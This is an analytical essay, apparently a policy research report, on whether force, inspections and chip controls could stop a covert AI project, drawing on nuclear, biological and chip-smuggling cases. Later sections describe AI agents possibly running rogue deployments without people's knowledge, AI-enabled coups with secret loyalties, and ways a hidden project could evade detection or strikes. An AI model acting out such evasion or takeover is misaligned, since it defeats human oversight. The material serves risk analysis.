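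Defenders of the strike say it bought time. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera* argues that without it, American forces might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. Ford's master's thesis, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), claims more modestly that such strikes mainly buy time and attention, and that later strikes work less well. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence partly supports the defenders, since she agrees that the strike forced Iraq onto a harder technical route.

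Whether Iraq lost time overall depends on what it could have done with Osirak. To make plutonium for a bomb there, it would have had to deceive inspectors and French engineers, and France could have cut off the fuel. The Independent (2021) reported that American documents released that year strongly suggest the European builders had already quietly contained the danger. If so, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to lead to a bomb, and Iraq replaced it with a secret programme that nobody was watching. Saddam might eventually have started such a programme anyway, because he was at war with Iran and regarded Israel as an enemy. But the timing makes Braut-Hegghammer's account fairly persuasive.

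Foreign governments largely lost track of the new programme. When the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq in January 1991, after the invasion of Kuwait, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the campaign. After the war, UN inspectors found more than twenty. They were surprised by the programme's size and by how close it had come to producing a bomb, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

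The 1991 war is therefore a better test of force against a hidden programme than the raid on Osirak. The strongest air force in the world bombed Iraq for six weeks and missed many of the sites because it did not know about them. Inspectors then dismantled the programme on the ground, but only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the programme might well have succeeded.

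### Al-Kibar, 2007

Al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, was a secret site that Syria had never declared to the IAEA. But by 2007 Israel had obtained photographs from inside the building, which showed a reactor much like one in North Korea. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme because they had not found the other facilities needed to make a bomb. President George W. Bush decided not to attack, but Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007.

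Syria cleared the wreckage, put up a new building and denied that there had been a reactor. Nobody has found evidence that it tried to build another.

Recent findings support Israel's view of the site. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in September 2026 that the reactor was a type that could quickly produce material for nuclear weapons (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors who visited an excavation there in August saw cooling equipment consistent with a reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

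The same investigation also found around 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal that the strike had missed, mostly in the form of reactor fuel. It had stayed hidden for nearly nineteen years, through a long civil war. According to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), inspectors got full access to suspicious sites only in August 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government and American diplomacy with Syria and Israel. Syria could do little with the fuel without a reactor, so missing it did not undo what the strike had achieved.

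The strike on Syria's reactor is the strongest case for bombing a secret programme, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The programme depended on that one reactor, which Syria had built with North Korean help and could not easily replace. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that a state at such an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, or fail to find another supplier. The civil war that began in 2011 made a second attempt even less likely.

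Israel also said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Assad not to retaliate. *The Begin Doctrine*, a comparison of the two Israeli strikes by INSS, a security institute in Tel Aviv, lists all-out war among the risks of such attacks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require an attacker to identify its target publicly. This is a sensible safeguard against abuse, but it would make it harder for the attacked country to pretend nothing had happened.

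### Iraq, 2003

American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq until 1991, and their wish not to do so again helped lead them to overestimate it later. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium, but it wanted them for ordinary artillery rockets. The agencies also relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and later admitted that he had invented them.

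UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By the following March, they had visited hundreds of sites and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. More than a thousand American-led investigators then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The inspectors had been right, and giving them a few more months would have done very little harm by comparison. A covert AI project could put leaders under more pressure to act early, since they might believe it was months from superintelligence. They would also have to rely on much the same kinds of evidence, such as purchases with several possible uses and informants whose stories are hard to check.

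Occupying Iraq settled whether the weapons existed, which bombing could not have done, but no country could occupy China to search for a secret data centre.

### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors were still visiting Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. They knew that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel began bombing on 13 June. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped some of the world's largest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. The United States also fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex in Isfahan.

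The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). American officials disagreed about how long this would delay Iran. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. Such estimates depend heavily on what Iran is trying to do. Replacing large plants takes years, but if Iran still has its uranium enriched to 60%, it might need only a small plant to finish enriching enough for a bomb, because more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work is already done.

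Nobody outside Iran can say where all that uranium is. Before the attacks, Iran had enough for as many as ten weapons, and experts fear that it may be moving the uranium to undeclared places (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA said in a confidential report that it had no information on the stockpile and could not carry out its monitoring duties (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026).

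The IAEA may also have lost track of an entire enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. The inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers also targeted.

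Inspectors returned to Iran later in 2025, but only to facilities unaffected by the strikes, according to the IAEA (2025). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that another war began on 28 February 2026 and that attackers hit nuclear facilities again. In June, the United States and Iran signed an interim deal under which the IAEA would supervise work on the uranium. Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen", but Iran kept refusing access to the bombed sites. In September, it argued that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" while it was under continuous attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. By 18 November, Iran was tying the inspectors' return to a wider agreement, Grossi told the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The next day, the United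 States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The strikes still achieved something, since both Iran and the IAEA said as of June 2026 that Iran had not been enriching uranium. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that an attack on Iran could speed up its acquisition of a nuclear weapon, but there is no sign so far that it has built one. She also warned that attacks can drive programmes underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. The warning about programmes going underground seems at least partly right, since outsiders can no longer see Iran's most dangerous material. The strikes damaged a large programme that the attackers could monitor, but left them unable to monitor what remains. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what Iran has done with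 the uranium.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

States have now attacked data centres too, though not secret ones. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. This disrupted services for businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

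Amazon soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. On 15 September, about six months after the attacks, the company said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). A zone is a group of data centres kept separate so that a failure in one zone does not affect the others. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and exceeded what the system was designed to survive. Amazon was still replacing the equipment and gave no completion date.

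The drones put the machines out of action for at least six months, a long time for Amazon, which planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. But the war probably slowed the repairs, and Amazon could serve many of its customers from elsewhere in the meantime. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

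### Would an AI project be easier to destroy?

| | Nuclear weapons programme | Covert AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Often a few specialised plants | One data centre or several |
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None, but it needs advanced chips |
| Replacing equipment | Slow without foreign suppliers or a skilled workforce | Fairly quick if chips are available, very hard if they are not |
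| What can survive a strike | Scientists, designs and stored uranium | Researchers, code and copies of the weights |
| Evidence left behind | Radioactive particles | Nothing that shows what the chips computed |

A data centre is much easier to damage than Fordow. Its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, its chips need steady power, and the attacks on Amazon's data centres show that drones can disable one for months. An attacker that found a covert AI project in an ordinary building would therefore have little trouble wrecking the building.

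A project could keep most of its work even if a strike destroyed its building. Suppose a model needs nine months of training and a strike destroys every chip after eight months. If the only copy of the partly trained model was in the building, the project has to start again. If there is another copy elsewhere, the project needs only one more month of training once it has new chips, so the strike delays it by roughly the time it takes to replace the hardware, however much training it had already done.

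Iran's missing uranium is the closest nuclear equivalent to that second copy, because it preserves years of enrichment work. But Iran can't duplicate the uranium, so attackers who found and destroyed it would know that the work was gone. They could not know this after destroying a copy of a model, because another copy might exist.

Cutting off the supply of chips may therefore matter more than bombing. A small state or criminal group that lost 10,000 smuggled chips in a strike would be in a similar position to Syria after 2007 if governments had since closed off the supply. It would still have a model and people who knew how to improve it, but it might never get enough hardware to continue. China would be more like the advanced nuclear states in Braut-Hegghammer's brief, which have the technology to rebuild faster and leaders with more reason to do so. It has its own chip industry and could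 divert chips from ordinary data centres. A strike might also persuade an undecided Chinese government to make the project a national priority, as the raid on Osirak seems to have done in Iraq.

Splitting a project among several sites would further reduce the damage from a strike. If a project divided its chips equally among 20 sites, an attacker that found and destroyed ten sites would at most double the time needed to finish the computation. A nuclear programme can also spread out, as Iraq's did in the 1980s, but it can't divide a single reactor among several sites.

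Killing the people who work on a programme can also slow it. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Similar killings could badly hurt a small AI project, because few people know how to train advanced models. The losses would matter less if AI systems were doing most of the research.

Checking whether a strike on an AI programme had worked would also be harder. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at one of three places connected with al-Kibar in samples taken in 2024, seventeen years after Israel bombed the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Inspectors at a bombed data centre could count the broken chips and perhaps trace who had bought them, but they would find no comparable evidence of where a copy of the model had gone.

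## What inspectors and police missed: Biopreparat, Aum Shinrikyo and smuggled AI chips

Iraq hid most of its nuclear sites from foreign intelligence services for nearly ten years, and the Soviet Union kept a huge biological weapons programme secret for about fifteen. In Japan, a religious sect made nerve agent at a compound whose address the police knew. More recently, smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China despite American export controls. These cases show how well governments detect and locate secret programmes, which they have to do before force can be of any use.

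### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing biological weapons. Two years later it set up Biopreparat, which officially did civilian work such as making vaccines. Biopreparat secretly developed weapons, as did the Soviet military's own laboratories. Zilinskas, an expert on biological weapons, describes the combined programme as the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in the world. Estimates of its staff run to about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, and it lasted until at least 1992.

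The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The first big clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 68 deaths. According to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, news reached the West six months later, when an émigré newspaper in West Germany reported that an explosion had killed as many as a thousand people.

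When Soviet officials presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, some prominent American scientists found it plausible. An obituary of a Soviet defector in The Guardian (2001) is therefore too generous in saying that Western experts never accepted it. An American-led team disproved the story only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, by visiting the city and working out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

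In the 1970s, American satellites photographed suspicious laboratories, including the one at Sverdlovsk. But a building for growing bacteria looks much the same from above whether it makes vaccines or weapons.

Western governments learned far more from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 while at a scientific conference. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy chief, defected in 1992 and gave more details.

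The programme continued after American and British officials found out about it. They complained privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered an end to it, but his officials did not obey, according to a 2012 history quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

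The case also suggests that insiders may talk much less often than one would hope. In the earlier example of a covert AI project, each person who knew the secret had an assumed 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year. FAS says that between 1,000 and 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. If 2,000 people knew enough to expose the programme, that rate would have produced about 30 exposures in the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If he was the only one who exposed it, the true rate was about a thirtieth of the assumed one. At that rate, a covert AI project with a thousand staff who knew the secret would have about a 3% chance of exposure each year, rather than 63%.

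This is only one case, from a police state that seldom let its scientists travel. An American company could not stop its engineers from going to a journalist, but a Chinese or American military project could come closer to Soviet conditions.

Some insiders also do not realise they have anything to reveal. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work violated the treaty, according to The Guardian. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions. Engineers on a covert AI project might similarly believe that their government was entitled to run it. This supports Scher's suggestion that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, because staff who had heard the declaration would recognise that the project was one.

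### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy apocalyptic sect with thousands of members, including trained scientists. After failing to gain influence in elections, it sought more violent methods and set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 were the first lethal uses of nerve agent by a non-state group, according to Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*.

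The police had many chances to connect the sect to serious crimes before the subway attack.

| Date | What happened | What the police did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Sect members murdered a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son | Found a sect badge in the family's home but treated the case as a disappearance |
| June 1994 | The Matsumoto attack killed eight people, one of whom died years later | Focused on a local man whose wife was among the victims |
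| July 1994 | People living near the sect's compound complained of fumes | Tested the soil and by November had found traces left by sarin |
| January 1995 | A national newspaper reported the soil results | Continued to investigate |
| February 1995 | Sect members abducted a notary's clerk in Tokyo | Planned raids for 22 March |
| 20 March 1995 | The sect attacked the Tokyo subway | Raided the sect two days later |

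By November 1994 the police had physical evidence linking the compound to the weapon used in Matsumoto, but they did not raid it for another four months. This was partly because Japan divides its police by prefecture, and the sect's crimes were spread over several. Police were also wary of acting against a legally recognised religion, because the pre-war government had persecuted religious groups. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until April 1995, so officers had to tie the sect to a particular attack or abduction.

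Parliament could have removed this last obstacle years earlier by banning the possession of nerve agents, much as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban unmonitored clusters of AI chips. But a ban would not have made the prefectural police forces share information with one another.

During the delay, the sect attacked the subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. It did so to disrupt the raids, which members in the armed forces had reportedly warned it about. A covert AI project warned of a raid might likewise copy its model elsewhere or start using it before it was ready.

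But the slow investigation also did some good. Fearing discovery after the newspaper report in January, the sect destroyed most of its nerve agent and disguised the production building. The same fear helped to provoke the subway attack, but the sarin used there was a hurried, impure replacement, and a better batch would probably have killed many more people.

About 2,500 officers took part in the raids of 22 March. They found large stocks of chemicals but not the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, who hid in a compartment at the compound until police found him in May. While he was still free, members tried to release poison gas at a Tokyo station but failed. The raids and arrests ended the weapons programme, and courts later sentenced Asahara and twelve followers to death. The case is encouraging evidence that police can stop a weapons programme at a domestic site, although they needed to act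 sooner.

The sect's biological weapons failed. The Strategist reports that in 1990 sect members sprayed what they thought was botulinum toxin near the parliament and American military bases, and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some birds and pets died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

The study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), based partly on interviews with former members, describes the sect's difficulties with its weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that growing bacteria takes practical experience, while a properly trained chemist can largely follow instructions (quoted in Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

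Secrecy probably made this lack of experience harder to fix. The sect had to choose its weapons staff from its own followers, and could not ask an outside expert why its attacks kept failing. The Soviet programme was also secret but highly competent, because the government could assign good scientists to it and give them respectable institutes to work in. Secrecy therefore seems to handicap a small group much more than a state.

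An AI group might also learn from its mistakes faster than Aum did. It could test a model privately within hours of changing it, while the sect mainly tested its weapons by attacking people. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect. The failures mainly gave the police more time, which they did not use well.

### How many AI chips have smugglers moved?

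The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000.

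The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Malaysia is only one of several smuggling routes.

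The main prosecutions since the start of 2025 vary greatly in size. Most of the quantities below come from Epoch AI, and most of the charges are unproven.

| Case | Charges announced | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore | February 2025 | About 15,600 H100-equivalents | $390 million |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Tens of millions of dollars |
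| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 older A100 chips | $3.9 million |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | At least $160 million, including attempted exports |
| Super Micro Computer staff | March 2026, widened in December | About 141,000 H100-equivalents | $2.5 billion |
| Three people accused of false export certificates | March 2026 | 750 servers | $170 million |
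| Owner of a Californian technology company | October 2026 | Not stated | More than $300 million |

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the certificates case and the arrest on 19 March of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. On 8 December, prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, and accused the group of diverting servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company (US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Only Liaw is awaiting trial. Shao and the other defendant are at large, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

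The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In April, Epoch AI thought they involved different supply chains, but the December indictment now connects them, so the list may count some chips twice.

### How the smuggling came to light

Investigators mostly followed paperwork. Bloomberg journalists found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Other reporters talked to the sellers, who can legally sell restricted chips inside China. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

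Physical inspections may have missed a diversion even when inspectors went to the right address. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro group showed American inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China.

The authorities also acted late. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege in the Super Micro indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the first charges. At the average price in the case, that sum would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The servers probably went to several buyers, but if one owner had run them all at 40% of their rated speed, they could have done about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in those ten months. That is about 300 times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

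The Commerce Department did, however, put a hold on shipments to the company at the centre of the case long before prosecutors announced charges. A hold needs much less proof than an arrest, and it can stop chips that have not yet left.

### Whistleblower rewards and chip tracking

In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). They could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). A $100 million fine would bring the informant at least $10 million, which might tempt a warehouse manager or a smuggler's accountant. The reward would be less tempting to someone in China who expected to be arrested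 for reporting.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. A House committee approved it a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). It is now one of three chip measures in the annual defence bill (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). On 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the bill that week (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

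The act as drafted would allow inspections, written assurances from companies, or chips that send out a location signal. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could do it.

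Smugglers already falsify documents, so another written assurance would probably add little. Laiba Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. That version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements. The objection about notice seems right, though even a surprise visit would fail if inspectors counted servers without checking that they worked. A location signal would be harder to fake with an empty box. None of these methods would find the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

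### Known addresses and unknown purposes

In these cases, governments often knew where to look but did not know, or could not prove, what was happening there. Western analysts had pictures of Soviet laboratories more than a decade before Pasechnik explained what the laboratories were for. Japanese police knew where Aum's compound was and could have gone there at any time. This suggests that a covert AI project may be at least as likely to operate in a known building as in an undiscovered one. In that case, employees, auditors and customers would be more likely to notice something wrong than analysts studying satellite images.

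People with inside knowledge were the best source on Biopreparat, and brokers told journalists a lot about chip smuggling. In the Aum case, neighbours noticed fumes and a laboratory linked them to sarin. But Pasechnik spoke only after fifteen years of the Biopreparat programme, and the Japanese police did not act decisively on good evidence until after a second massacre. A covert AI project might need only two or three years, so an informant who took as long as Pasechnik would probably come too late.

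These examples may also make secret programmes look easier to expose than they are, because historians can study only the ones that were exposed. If ten governments ran secret programmes and three were found out, historians would know about only those three. Exposure can also depend heavily on whether a government chooses to disclose its programme. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993, although foreign governments had long suspected the programme.

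Epoch AI had to guess what share of the diverted chips investigators and journalists had detected. It assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 300,000 chips were detected, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. Chip smugglers may not be much like tax evaders, so the true rate could be almost anywhere in that range.

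Anthrax bacteria multiply, so nobody could have worked out the size of the Soviet programme from what it bought. Missing AI chips are easier to estimate because the chips come from a few factories, whose operators know how many they made. Subtracting the chips accounted for from that total gives the maximum number that could be missing, even if no smuggler is ever caught. That maximum will be too low if inspectors mistake dummy servers for real ones.

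## Whether a secret project is more dangerous than a visible one

People who call a covert AI project more dangerous than a visible one may mean that it is more likely to cause a disaster if it succeeds, that it is more likely to succeed, or that it is harder to stop. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a visible project has a 50% chance of building superintelligence and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control of it, while a covert project has a 5% chance of building it and, if it does, a 60% chance of losing control. The covert project is six times as likely to end in disaster if it succeeds, but its overall risk is 3%, compared with 5% for the visible one. If a halt stopped only the visible project, the 3% risk from the covert one would remain.

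### Fewer people who could notice a mistake

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The evaluators concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running without people's knowledge. A secret project could have similar agents but no outside evaluators to warn it about this risk.

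Outside testing of the known companies is still limited, though, so for now a project that hides from outside evaluators escapes a fairly weak check. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that every question to the companies needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. The evaluators therefore could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and the companies could redact what they provided. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

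A secret project avoids scrutiny from critics, customers and most of its own potential dissenters. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. An engineer worried about a visible company's model can resign and explain why, but doing so on a covert project might mean confessing to a crime or revealing a state secret. In the model of AI competition in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that is found to have ignored safety earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. A covert project may have no product, so this penalty may not apply to it.

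An accident on a covert project would also be less likely to serve as a warning. Soviet officials lied about the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, and the project's owners would have the same reason to lie about an escaped AI agent when other countries most needed to know what it was.

### Would a lawbreaker be more reckless?

A ban would drive away the developers who most respect the law, and probably many of those who most fear AI. The people who carried on would include those who think the danger is exaggerated and those willing to take the risk. If they feared discovery, they would also have to work quickly, which would leave less time for careful testing.

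*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a game between two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the outcome it calls "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. If the second state thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh that chance, both states pause.

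*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, has a more reassuring result. In its model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are no more than moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. A halt weakens this reassurance because it makes catching up easier.

These are models of states that can see each other, and nobody has data on how careful illegal AI developers would be. The selection argument seems strongest for private groups, because their members would have to choose to break the law. It is weaker for governments, which can assign cautious scientists to a secret project and may start one only because they suspect a rival of cheating. Reckless groups can also be incompetent, as Aum Shinrikyo was.

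### Sole command of an AI workforce

A project that kept perfect control of its AI could also cause a disaster. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to seize a country. Dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did those jobs and obeyed one leader would remove this restraint.

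Developers could also give their systems secret loyalties. An AI loyal to a company's chief executive might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped design, until one of them controlled military robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and hack into armed forces. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

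Secrecy makes all this easier. Auditors can't look for secret loyalties in a model they have never heard of, and nobody can demand a share of its abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, and give several independent groups access to the models, but a covert project would reveal itself by doing any of these things.

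However, the people they consider most likely to stage such a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, most of whom work for well-known institutions. A company whose AI is already used in ministries and armies has a route to power that a hidden laboratory lacks. It would also have far more AI workers. They estimate that the largest AI company could have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, enough to run between a million and 10 billion AI systems if each needed as much computation as a human brain. At the same rate, a hidden project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could run between a hundred and a million. A million tireless experts might be able to take over a country, though a hundred probably could not. A government's own covert project is the most worrying case, because its leaders would already have soldiers and an administration.

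### A race between two teams

Visible projects can also be dangerous, because developers who can see their competitors may hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this haste. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

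- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- **Safety level**, *s*, is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity**, *e*, is how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

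A team's score is its capability minus its safety level *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing.

Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, choose the same safety level, *s*, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team's expected payoff rises by *dse*/*µ*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/2. The team stops lowering its safety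 level when these two effects are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. A strong team takes more precautions because it will probably win anyway.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1, the second team would give up all its precautions to win, because losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader can therefore take only as many precautions as its lead allows without falling behind. If it is 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. For other levels of enmity, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

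Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

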